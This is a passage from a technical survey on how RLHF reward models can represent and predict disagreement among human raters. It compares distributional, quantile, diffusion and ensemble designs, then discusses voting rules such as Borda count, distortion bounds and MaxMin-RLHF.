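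Aiyer and Shao derived these numbers for the worst case, in which a user's answer on one task does not help predict their preferences on the next. If a rater prefers short answers on most prompts, comparisons on different prompts can partly replace exact repetitions. Shirali and colleagues rely on this to train a model on pairs of votes by the same person about different prompts. Knowing which votes came from the same person is therefore useful even if nobody sees the same question twice.

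### A collection checklist

Public datasets differ greatly in how much of this information they keep. The table, based on figures from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, compares Community Alignment with PRISM and HH (Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness).

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
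| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Labels separated by rater | No | Yes | Yes |

A developer who wants to study the structure of disagreement should plan for the following:

- Rater identifiers. Attach a random identifier to every label, and record the order in which the rater saw the responses. This costs almost nothing, and finding camps is impossible without it. Store personal traits in broad categories, since a detailed profile could reveal who a rater is.
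- A shared core of items. Have about twenty raters label each of a few hundred items, and use fewer raters for the rest. Include some deliberately diverse responses in the core, and mark which ones they are.
- Repeated labels. Ask raters to repeat some comparisons, following the earlier routine for checking consistency.
- Some absolute ratings. Ask the same raters whether each response is acceptable and whether it is excellent. A comparison can't show whether a rater liked both responses or neither.
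- Some choices among three or more responses. Keep the full set of options with each choice.
- Unaggregated release. Publish every label, including ties, and flag suspicious labels without deleting them, so that other researchers can apply their own filters and weights.

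## Training a reward model to predict disagreement

During training, the policy writes far more responses than people could rate, so a developer who wants to take disagreement into account needs a reward model that predicts it from the text alone. Reward models differ in what they output, from a single score to a set of reward functions, and the form of the output limits which kinds of disagreement they can represent. A simple test is whether the output can distinguish Opposed ends, where half the ratings are 1s and half are 5s, from Even spread, where all five ratings are equally common.

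### A single score

The two simplest designs are the Bradley-Terry models from the first section, trained with either the majority-label loss, which needs only one label per pair, or the soft-label loss, which needs several votes per pair. Both give each response a single number, so they can't distinguish Opposed ends from Even spread.

A developer may not need to train on soft labels (the full distribution of raters' labels) to get realistic vote shares. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade the severity of cyberbullying comments. All five raters agreed on the grade for only 4.1% of the comments. Adjusting the probabilities of a model trained on majority labels captured most of the gain from training on soft labels. The same was true for datasets on abuse and irony.

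The standard adjustment, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's raw scores by one number $T$. With $T=2$, a Bradley-Terry model's prediction for a reward difference of 3 would fall from 95% to 82%. Because the pairs would stay in the same order, from the most one-sided to the closest, temperature scaling can correct overconfidence but can't help a developer find the pairs that divide people most.

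Soft labels also need to come from people. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, trained models to recognize handwritten digits. Models trained on people's soft labels were uncertain in similar ways to people, while models trained on synthetic soft labels were not. Recognizing digits is very different from predicting preferences, but the result suggests that if developers generate soft labels with an AI judge, their model's uncertainty may not resemble people's.

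### Distributional preference learning

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) largely began the work on distributional reward models, which output a range of possible rewards for each response. The paper started from hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, which instructions they followed and whether they made a careless mistake. The model's output is meant to show how much a response's value varies with this context.

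One version is the Gaussian reward model from the previous section, which predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, so it needs only plain comparisons. Even if both values were correct, they would show only that Opposed ends (standard deviation 2) has more spread than Even spread (1.41), not that the ratings are distributed in a different shape, because a bell curve has one peak. The model would give the same output for Even spread as for a response with 25 ratings of 1, 50 of 3 and 25 of 5. Comparisons alone also don't determine the scale of its standard deviations.

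The other version sets up a row of evenly spaced reward values $u_1,\dots,u_n$ and predicts a probability for each. Its loss is

$$-\log\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\hat p(u_i\mid A)\,\hat p(u_j\mid B)\,w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i > u_j$, 0 if $u_i < u_j$ and ½ if they are equal. This output can have several peaks, and comparisons can sometimes reveal them. Against a response that everyone rates 4, Opposed ends would win 50% of votes and Even spread only 30%, counting ties as half. But many datasets compare each response with just one other, so the model has to fill in the rest from similar responses to other prompts. The loss also treats a rater's values for A and B as independent, which is wrong if the same people tend to like both.

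Siththaranjan and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's value was its number. From 0.8 upwards, its value was either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. The models correctly gave the options above 0.8 a high variance.

They then used Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by one standard and half by the other. To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, they calculated

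$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the predicted means}}{\text{variance of the predicted means}+\text{average predicted variance}}.$$

A low $r^2$ indicates a lot of hidden context. For the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the other version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower values on the combined data show that the models detected the mix of two standards, although the data did not label which standard applied to which pair.

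Like Krippendorff's alpha, $r^2$ rises when a dataset contains more responses that are obviously good or bad. A low value also doesn't show why people disagreed, because careless mistakes count as hidden context.

### Learning the spread from graded comparisons

Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance design to use graded labels. They assume that a rater's reward difference between two responses follows a bell curve:

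$$r_A-r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho s_A s_B\bigr).$$

A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The correlation $\rho$ reflects the fact that a rater usually values similar responses similarly. The team set it in proportion to the share of raters who called the pair a tie. The loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed label shares $q_c$ and the predicted shares $p_c$,

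$$\text{KL} = \sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

which is zero when the two match.

The fixed cut-offs provide a scale that plain comparisons lack. The best-fitting standard deviation of the difference is close to zero if every rater calls a pair a tie, and about 1.8 if the five possible answers are equally common. If half the raters significantly prefer A and half significantly prefer B, a larger standard deviation always fits better. The design can therefore distinguish indifference from strong opposition, as long as raters mean roughly the same thing by "slightly" and "significantly". It can't show whether a wide spread comes from two groups of raters.

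### Predicting the share of each rating

When raters have scored each response separately, the model can predict the share of raters who would give it each rating from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues trained a category model of this kind on HelpSteer2, again with the KL divergence as the loss. The best prediction for Opposed ends is 50% for 1 and 50% for 5, while the best prediction for Even spread is 20% for every rating. This design can therefore distinguish all four example responses.

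To score how divisive a response is, the team multiplied the predicted chances of the lowest and highest ratings, $P(1)\times P(5)$. This product is half the chance that two random raters give a 1 and a 5, so it is a simple measure of polarization. It equals 0.25 for Opposed ends, 0.04 for Even spread, and 0 for both Near split and Middle cluster. It misses Near split because nobody used the ends of the scale. A developer could calculate the opposition index or the Esteban-Ray index from the same predicted histogram to detect Near split as well.

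The KL divergence also ignores the order of the ratings. If everyone gave a response a 5, a model that predicted 10% for 5 and 90% for 4 would have the same loss as one that predicted 10% for 5 and 90% for 1. The earth mover's distance accounts for the order by measuring how far the predicted ratings would have to move, on average, to match the observed ones. It is 0.9 for the first prediction and 3.6 for the second.

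The choice among these losses made little difference when Zhang and Çöltekin compared them. On toxicity, the rank correlation between predicted and true variance was 0.307 with the earth mover's distance and 0.298 with the KL divergence. On hate speech, it was 0.454 and 0.445. A model that predicted only the share of ratings in the upper half of the scale did almost as well, at 0.290 on toxicity and 0.435 on hate speech.

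### Detecting the pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these designs could identify diverging pairs, in which some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. They measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen non-diverging pair. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

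Each design had its own disagreement score. For single-score models, a smaller reward difference counted as more disagreement. For mean-and-variance models, the team calculated $|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(s_A+s_B)$, choosing $\lambda$ on separate data. A lower value meant more disagreement. The category model used the product of the two extreme ratings. The table also shows each model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices. The team trained all the models in the table except Skywork and Nemotron, two existing reward models.

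| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Squared error, combined labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
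| Squared error, every label | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, plain comparisons | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded comparisons | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating categories | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

No single-score model did better than chance, and training on every rater's label did not help. An AUROC below 0.5 means that diverging pairs tended to get larger reward differences than other pairs, possibly because responses must differ noticeably before some people strongly prefer one and others strongly prefer the other, whereas pairs that everyone calls a tie are often nearly the same. AI judges had a similar problem. A language model asked to compare MultiPref responses named a winner for 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of pairs on which raters agreed.

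The distributional models did only slightly better. Each test set had 500 pairs, but probably only about 55 in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2 were diverging, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.07 or 0.08. A score of 0.582 is barely distinguishable from chance, and the difference between 0.582 and 0.648 could be partly luck.

Even an AUROC of 0.648 is of limited practical use. Suppose 15% of pairs are diverging, and the disagreement scores of diverging and other pairs follow two bell curves of equal width. If a developer flagged the 10% of pairs with the highest scores, only about 30% of the flagged pairs would be diverging, twice the rate among all pairs. The scores would therefore help in choosing which pairs to send to additional raters, but they would be a poor basis for deciding automatically how to treat any one pair.

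The model trained on plain comparisons, which used the loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues, was also poor at predicting preferences, with an accuracy of 53.3% on MultiPref. On Anthropic's data, Siththaranjan and colleagues' own version matched raters' judgments of helpfulness 68.4% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a standard reward model. The model may have been hard to train with this loss on the smaller datasets, so its poor results don't rule out learning to predict disagreement from plain comparisons.

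### Quantiles

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the ratings falls. The median, for example, is the 50% quantile. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict a series of evenly spaced quantiles. For a quantile $\tau$ and a prediction $q$, the loss for a rating $y$ is

$$\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

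The loss for the 30% quantile penalizes predictions that are too high more than twice as much per point as predictions that are too low. For the ratings of Opposed ends, predicting 1 gives an average loss of 0.6, predicting 3 gives 1 and predicting 5 gives 1.4, so the model learns to predict 1.

| Example | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed ends | 1 | 1 | 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
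| Near split | 2 | 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Even spread | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Middle cluster | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The quantiles distinguish all four responses and also work on a 100-point scale, where a category model would need a hundred outputs. For Opposed ends, every median between 1 and 5 has the same loss, so the median the model predicts is arbitrary. Wang, He and colleagues also point out that quantiles can cross, meaning the model may predict a higher value for the 30% quantile than for the 50% one.

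Dorka's model needs absolute scores for separate attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It predicts quantiles for each attribute and averages them across attributes, using weights that a second network, trained on comparisons, sets for each prompt. Dorka describes the result as a mixture of distributions that can show conflicting preferences as separate peaks, but averaging quantiles removes conflicts between attributes. If all raters give a response a 5 for helpfulness and a 1 for harmlessness, and the two attributes have equal weight, a true mixture would be half 1s and half 5s. Averaging gives a 3 at every quantile, which looks like complete agreement that the response is mediocre.

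The model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, slightly above the 90.8 of ArmoRM, a comparable model that predicts a single score per attribute. RewardBench only tests whether the better response gets the higher reward, so this result doesn't show whether the quantiles match the spread of people's ratings.

### Samples from a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data, and its best-known use is generating images. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues used one to generate rewards:

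1. A language model, whose weights stay fixed, turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h$.
2. During training, the developer mixes the response's known scores $r_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$, to get $r_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The step $t$ determines the amount of noise.
3. A small network receives $r_t$, $t$ and $h$, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of this prediction.
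4. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in ten steps. Doing this from 32 random starting points produces 32 possible rewards.

If raters gave similar training responses scores of 1 and 5 equally often, the samples should cluster around those two scores. The design can therefore distinguish Opposed ends from Even spread without assuming fixed categories or a bell curve. It takes about 1.6 times as long to run as a comparable single-score model.

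The main version of the model was trained on 569,000 responses with scores on up to 19 attributes. Another version was trained on 273,000 comparisons, which contain no scores, so the team assigned a pseudo-reward of 0.5 to the preferred response in each pair and −0.5 to the rejected one. They also added a Bradley-Terry loss to train the model to rank the preferred response higher. Pseudo-rewards can't show how far apart raters are, because a kind of response that wins half of its comparisons gets targets of 0.5 and −0.5 equally often, whether raters are indifferent or sharply divided.

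The team compared the main version's samples with the three to five human ratings for each HelpSteer2 response. As a baseline, they predicted the overall histogram of human ratings for every response. Of the three measures, only the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, accounts for how far apart the ratings are. The other two compare only the share of each rating. Lower is better for all three.

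| Attribute | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Overall histogram | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Overall histogram | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model was better on all three measures. For correctness, it had a smaller distance, but the overall histogram matched the shares of each rating better. Part of the average error of 0.8 points on the five-point scale is unavoidable with so few human ratings. Even if a model predicted the histogram of Even spread perfectly, its average distance from samples of four ratings would be 0.74.

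The predicted distributions also had several peaks more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, 63.2% of responses with both low and high human ratings had several predicted peaks, but so did 37.6% of responses whose ratings were at most 1 point apart. If a developer flagged every response with several predicted peaks, only about 34% of the flagged responses would have both low and high ratings, compared with 24% of all responses. The model may be more accurate than this, since a handful of ratings can easily miss real disagreement. Still, several predicted peaks are weak evidence that a particular response divides people.

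Wang, He and colleagues also trained a policy with the diffusion model's rewards. The policy scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two other reward models. But they had averaged all the samples and attributes into one number before training, so the policy received no information about disagreement.

### Disagreement between people or ignorance in the model

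A wide predicted distribution may reflect the model's ignorance rather than disagreement between people. If $y$ is a rating and $h$ is the information that the model extracts from the text, then

$$\text{Var}(y\mid h) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(y\mid\text{response})\mid h\bigr] + \text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y\mid\text{response}]\mid h\bigr).$$

The first term is the average disagreement between people about the same response. The second is the variation in average rating among responses that the model can't tell apart.

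Suppose half of the math answers in a dataset are correct, and every rater gives correct answers a 5 and wrong ones a 1. A model that can't check the math should predict half 1s and half 5s for every answer, the same histogram as Opposed ends, even though the raters agree on every one. Using a model that is better at math would fix this, but adding more training data of the same kind wouldn't. With limited data, the model will also make estimation errors, which can make its predicted distributions too wide or too narrow.

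Siththaranjan et al. and Dorka intend their distributions to describe variation in preferences, not the model's uncertainty, but their losses don't separate the two. The diffusion model has the same problem. Its training data had one set of scores per response, so it could learn how much scores vary only from the scores of similar responses.

With several ratings per response, the developer can isolate the first term by calculating the variance of each response's ratings, dividing by the number of ratings minus one to correct for small samples, and training a model to predict that variance directly. Variation between responses then doesn't enter the training target. In Zhang and Çöltekin's tests, direct prediction had the smallest or joint smallest squared error on all three datasets. The models that predicted histograms rarely gave a variance near zero, even for texts on which everyone agreed,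 which is the pattern the second term would produce. However, a predicted variance doesn't show the shape of the disagreement.

The diffusion model's settings also affect its predictions. At each step, the network makes one noise prediction with the text and one without it, and a setting called the guidance scale multiplies the difference between them. A scale of 1 gives the same result as the prediction made with the text, but the team used 7, which raised the model's score on RewardBench v2 from 57.6 to 65.6. Removing the noise in 100 steps should follow the learned process more closely than removing it in ten, but it lowered the score to 49.4. The settings that rank responses best may therefore not reproduce the learned distribution, and a developer should check whether the peaks persist under other settings.

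### An ensemble that matches the votes

Another design outputs no distribution for a single response. It uses an ensemble, a set of ordinary reward functions that each represent one consistent point of view. Halpern and colleagues call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if the share of its functions that prefer A to B matches the share of people who do. If function $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$ and $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer A, the requirement is

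$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat p-p^*)^2\bigr]\le\varepsilon, \qquad \hat p=\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A)>r_j(B)],$$

averaged over prompts and pairs of responses. If 70% of people prefer A, functions with a total weight of about 0.7 should prefer it too. The developer can then train a separate policy with each function. The method needs several votes per pair but no information about who cast them.

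Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of reward functions the ensemble needs is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. If the ensemble has one function for each of $k$ people drawn at random, the share of them who prefer A has an expected squared error of $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. The proof shows that a good small ensemble exists, but not how to find it. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

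Another theorem limits the total weight of outliers, which are functions that disagree with people more than twice as often as the best single function does, and shows that removing them does little harm to calibration. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so the best function disagrees with raters at least 37% of the time, and an outlier would have to disagree more than 74% of the time. Even the worst possible function disagrees only 63% of the time, so the theorem offers no protection on data this divided.

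In practice, the team built ensembles one function at a time:

1. Train the first reward model on the vote shares, using squared error.
2. Subtract the ensemble's predicted share from the observed share for each pair. If 60% of raters chose A and the first function prefers A, the remainder is $0.6-1=-0.4$.
3. Train the next reward model to predict the remainders. A negative one pushes it towards preferring B.
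4. Choose new weights for all the functions to minimize the total error, and repeat. With one function for A and one for B, the ideal weights for this pair are 0.6 and 0.4.

The team trained ensembles of up to eight functions on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR (human comparisons of summaries) and PersonalLLM (preferences simulated with reward models). They compared each ensemble's error with the lowest error possible for a single function that must predict a unanimous vote for one response in every pair. Ensembles of two to four functions had a lower error on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at about six.

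This standard is easy to beat on some of the datasets. If a share $m$ of raters is in the majority, the single function's squared error is $(1-m)^2$, while predicting a 50% vote for every pair has an error of $(m-0.5)^2$. The first error minus the second is $0.75-m$, so guessing 50% every time is better whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref (63%) and HelpSteer2 (74%). An ensemble of any reward function and its exact opposite would make that guess, so beating the standard on these datasets doesn't show that an ensemble has learned who or what divides people. The results are more informative for PersonalLLM (76%) and Reddit TL;DR (84%). A Bradley-Terry model with soft labels would be a better comparison, since it can also predict shares between 0% and 100%, although it would produce only one policy.

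When the team had the functions rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, the functions produced different rankings from each other. But inaccurate reward models would also produce different rankings.

Calibration also doesn't make the functions match real camps, because anonymous votes cannot identify the camps. If raters split 50 to 50 on every pair of responses among A, B and C, an ensemble with the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A is perfectly calibrated, but so is one with B, A, C and C, A, B. For the same reason, the ensemble can distinguish Opposed ends from Even spread only through votes that compare them with other responses, such as one that everyone rates 4.

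### Choosing a design

The labels that a developer has, or can afford to collect, usually settle the choice.

| Output | Labels needed | Can it separate Opposed ends from Even spread? |
|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | One label per item | No |
| One score, soft labels | Several votes per pair | No |
| Mean and variance | Graded comparisons | By the amount of spread, not its shape |
| Rating categories | Ratings, preferably several per response | Yes |
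| Quantiles | Ratings on any numerical scale | Yes, within one attribute |
| Diffusion samples | Ratings, possibly on many attributes | Yes, but not if trained on comparisons |
| Ensemble of reward functions | Several votes per pair | Only through votes against other responses |

If each response has several ratings on a short scale, the category model is the best starting point. It is simple to train, it had the highest AUROC in Zhang and colleagues' test, and developers can apply any polarization measure to its output. Its accuracy on HelpSteer2 was about 2.5 points below the best model's, so a developer may want to keep a separate model for ranking responses. A second output that predicts the variance directly would help show how much of the spread comes from the model's own uncertainty.

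For graded comparisons, the mean-and-variance model with fixed cut-offs is the better-supported choice because it detected more disagreement than single-score models without losing accuracy. Quantiles and diffusion models suit fine scales, and a diffusion model can also represent how scores on different attributes vary together. If the dataset has only one plain vote per pair, no design can reliably separate disagreement among people from the model's own uncertainty, so a single score is less misleading.

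An ensemble suits a developer who plans to train several policies. It helps such a developer to know who gave each label, which a histogram doesn't show. When Bisharat and colleagues predicted the distribution of labels for ironic texts, their predictions matched both men's and women's judgments better than those of a model trained on majority labels, but the gap in accuracy between the two groups stayed the same.

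Models that learn a numerical description of each rater, which Xu and Jurgens also survey, avoid this limit but need enough labels per rater. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) found that ensembles in which each member learns from particular raters have the same need. They worked well when every rater had labeled many items, but otherwise members could be left with too little data to learn from. Ensembles whose members were not tied to particular raters still predicted label shares better than a single soft-label model on every dataset tested.

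Whatever the design, the developer should test it on held-out items, each rated by about twenty people. The predicted histogram for each item should be closer to the human one than the histogram pooled across all items is, and items that divide people should get higher disagreement scores than items on which they agree. Hard factual questions with known answers are also worth including. If the model predicts two peaks for answers that well-informed raters all judge the same way, the peaks come from the model's uncertainty about the right answer.

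## Choosing how to combine conflicting preferences

A developer who can predict disagreement still has to decide how much reward a divisive response should get. Developers who train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also make this decision, often without noticing, because fitting one model to conflicting preferences amounts to applying a particular voting rule.

### The voting rule in standard training

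The rule is the Borda count, which scores a response by how often it beats the alternatives. If $p(a,c)$ is the share of raters who prefer response $a$ to response $c$, and a prompt has $n$ responses, then

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The core of the proof is short:

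1. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change in one response's reward has no effect on it. For response $a$, this condition works out to $\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$. The model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for $a$ as raters gave it.
2. Add ½ to both sides, as if $a$ had also tied with itself. The left side is now $W(r_a)$, where $W(t)=\sum_c\sigma(t-r_c)$ and the sum runs over all the responses.
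3. $W$ is the same function for every response, and it always rises with $t$. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward.

The proof assumes that the model can give each response any reward. A real reward model has to score similar responses similarly, so it follows the Borda order only approximately.

If all raters shared one reward function, the Borda order would match it. When raters differ, the Borda order still matches average reward if their deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. That condition fails when some responses divide people and others don't.

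### Why medium-length summaries win

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, who want summaries of different lengths. The first three rows of the table show each type's rewards. The last two rows show the Borda counts, first if users follow the Bradley-Terry model and then if they always choose the response with the higher reward.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
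|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Users who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Users who slightly prefer medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda count, Bradley-Terry users | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Borda count, consistent users | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Average reward ranks short and long summaries above medium ones, but Borda count ranks medium ones first. They differ because votes carry little information about how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, tripling the reward difference between two summaries from 1 point to 3 raises the probability of choosing the preferred one from 73% to 95%, which only about doubles its distance from an even split.

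With Bradley-Terry users, the fitted reward for medium summaries would be only 0.013 higher than for the others, which would hardly change a policy. The effect becomes large when users choose consistently. Whether medium summaries are the wrong choice is also debatable, since two of the three user types prefer them to short ones, two prefer them to long ones, and they give nobody a reward of 0.

The result in a second example from the same paper is harder to defend. Nine in ten users slightly prefer response B (reward 1) to response A (reward 0.5). The tenth finds B offensive and gives it −10, but gives A 0.5. B wins 56% of the votes, but its average reward is −0.1, while A's is 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a college admissions chatbot learns from mostly high-income users who would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students.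 The chatbot stops mentioning the grants, which helps most users a little and hurts the students who need the money.

Borda count also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. Suppose half of users give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. If the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives, the second response has a higher Borda count than the first. At 4%, the first has the higher count, although nobody's preferences have changed. More data would not fix this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited votes.

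Shirali and colleagues found both problems in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The team used the answers to infer rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Borda count put the third option first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. Ranking by average reward put "not at all likely" first, which was the Republicans' top choice. A moderate change in how often each option served as an alternative changed the Borda winner. Across 1,519 Pew questions, such changes could alter the Borda ranking in 306 and the top option in 136.

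These people were describing their own plans and didn't need to agree on one answer, so the survey shows how the rules' results differ but not which rule is better. This matters for preference data because a developer who samples many similar responses to a prompt may change which of the other responses wins.

Raters can also exploit the rule. A rater who favors A and sees B as its main rival can lower B's Borda count by voting for a poor response, C, over B. This matters little when paid raters don't know how a company will use their votes, but it matters more when a public vote decides how a system behaves.

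### How much average reward a voting rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far a training method can fall short of the best average. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. The number $\beta$ sets how consistently users choose. A method's distortion is the worst case, over all possible populations, of

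$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the policy that the method produces}},$$

given unlimited votes. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

When each user votes only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

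Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of Borda count is at most $D(\beta)^2$. They also showed that it is always above $D(\beta)$ when there are at least three responses, and at least about $\beta$, or twice the minimum, when $\beta$ is large.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper bound for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
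| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Distortion gets worse as users become more consistent, because consistent votes carry less information about how strongly people feel. For example, suppose that $\beta=5$ and that a fifth of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's average utility is 0.2, and every other response's is 0.08. But every pairwise vote splits about evenly, so the votes don't show which response is better. A method choosing among many responses will almost always miss A and pick one whose average utility is lower by a factor of 2.5.

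Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It trains a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other policy, though this policy may have to choose at random among several responses. The other policies include the one with the highest average utility, so the win rate limits how much better that one can be. Borda count compares the two policies only indirectly, through their results against all the other responses, so the factor $D(\beta)$ enters the proof of its upper bound on distortion twice.

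In practice, developers also limit how far training can move the policy from the original model. Under this limit, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$, while Nash learning's guarantee still holds. Distortion can become this large when raters mostly compare responses with one that the policy rarely produces. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but can be inaccurate on the responses that the policy does produce.

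These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower in real populations. The definition also takes average utility as the goal, so low distortion doesn't show that a method does well by a different goal.

### The rules on the four example responses

A developer who has ratings instead of votes can directly choose the rule for combining them. The table shows the results of several rules for the four responses that all have a mean rating of 3. The Borda row assumes that a person's rating of one response doesn't help predict their rating of another.

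| Rule | Opposed ends | Near split | Even spread | Middle cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Borda count among the four | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.43 | 2.72 |
| Average of the lower half of ratings | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Share of raters who gave a 4 or 5 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 25% |

The mean and Borda count leave all four responses tied. Subtracting part of the standard deviation from the mean, or averaging only the lower half of the ratings, puts Middle cluster first and Opposed ends last. Ranking by the share of satisfied raters puts Middle cluster last, because only a quarter of raters thought it better than average.

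None of these orders is a mistake. If people can ask for another answer when they dislike the first, maximizing the share who are satisfied is a sensible goal, and Opposed ends is a good response. If a bad answer could harm someone, the lower half matters more. A polarization index can't be used to choose between these goals, because it gives Opposed ends the same score in both situations.

### The case for average reward

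Average reward counts everyone equally and accounts for how strong their preferences are. It would make the admissions chatbot mention Pell Grants, and it would avoid the response that a tenth of users find offensive. It also doesn't depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

Average reward gives the most influence to people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous, and the method has no built-in way to distinguish a student who badly needs information from someone who feels just as strongly that an AI system should insult their opponents. It can also leave the same people badly served on every prompt, as long as others gain more than those people lose. Developers can't learn average reward from anonymous comparisons, so they need absolute ratings or labels that they can link to individual raters.

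### The case for protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training the policy for whichever group it serves worst. They first sort the raters into groups with an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It assigns raters to the reward model that best explains their choices, then retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it. The policy $\pi$ then maximizes the lowest group reward,

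$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r_u(y)\bigr],$$

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

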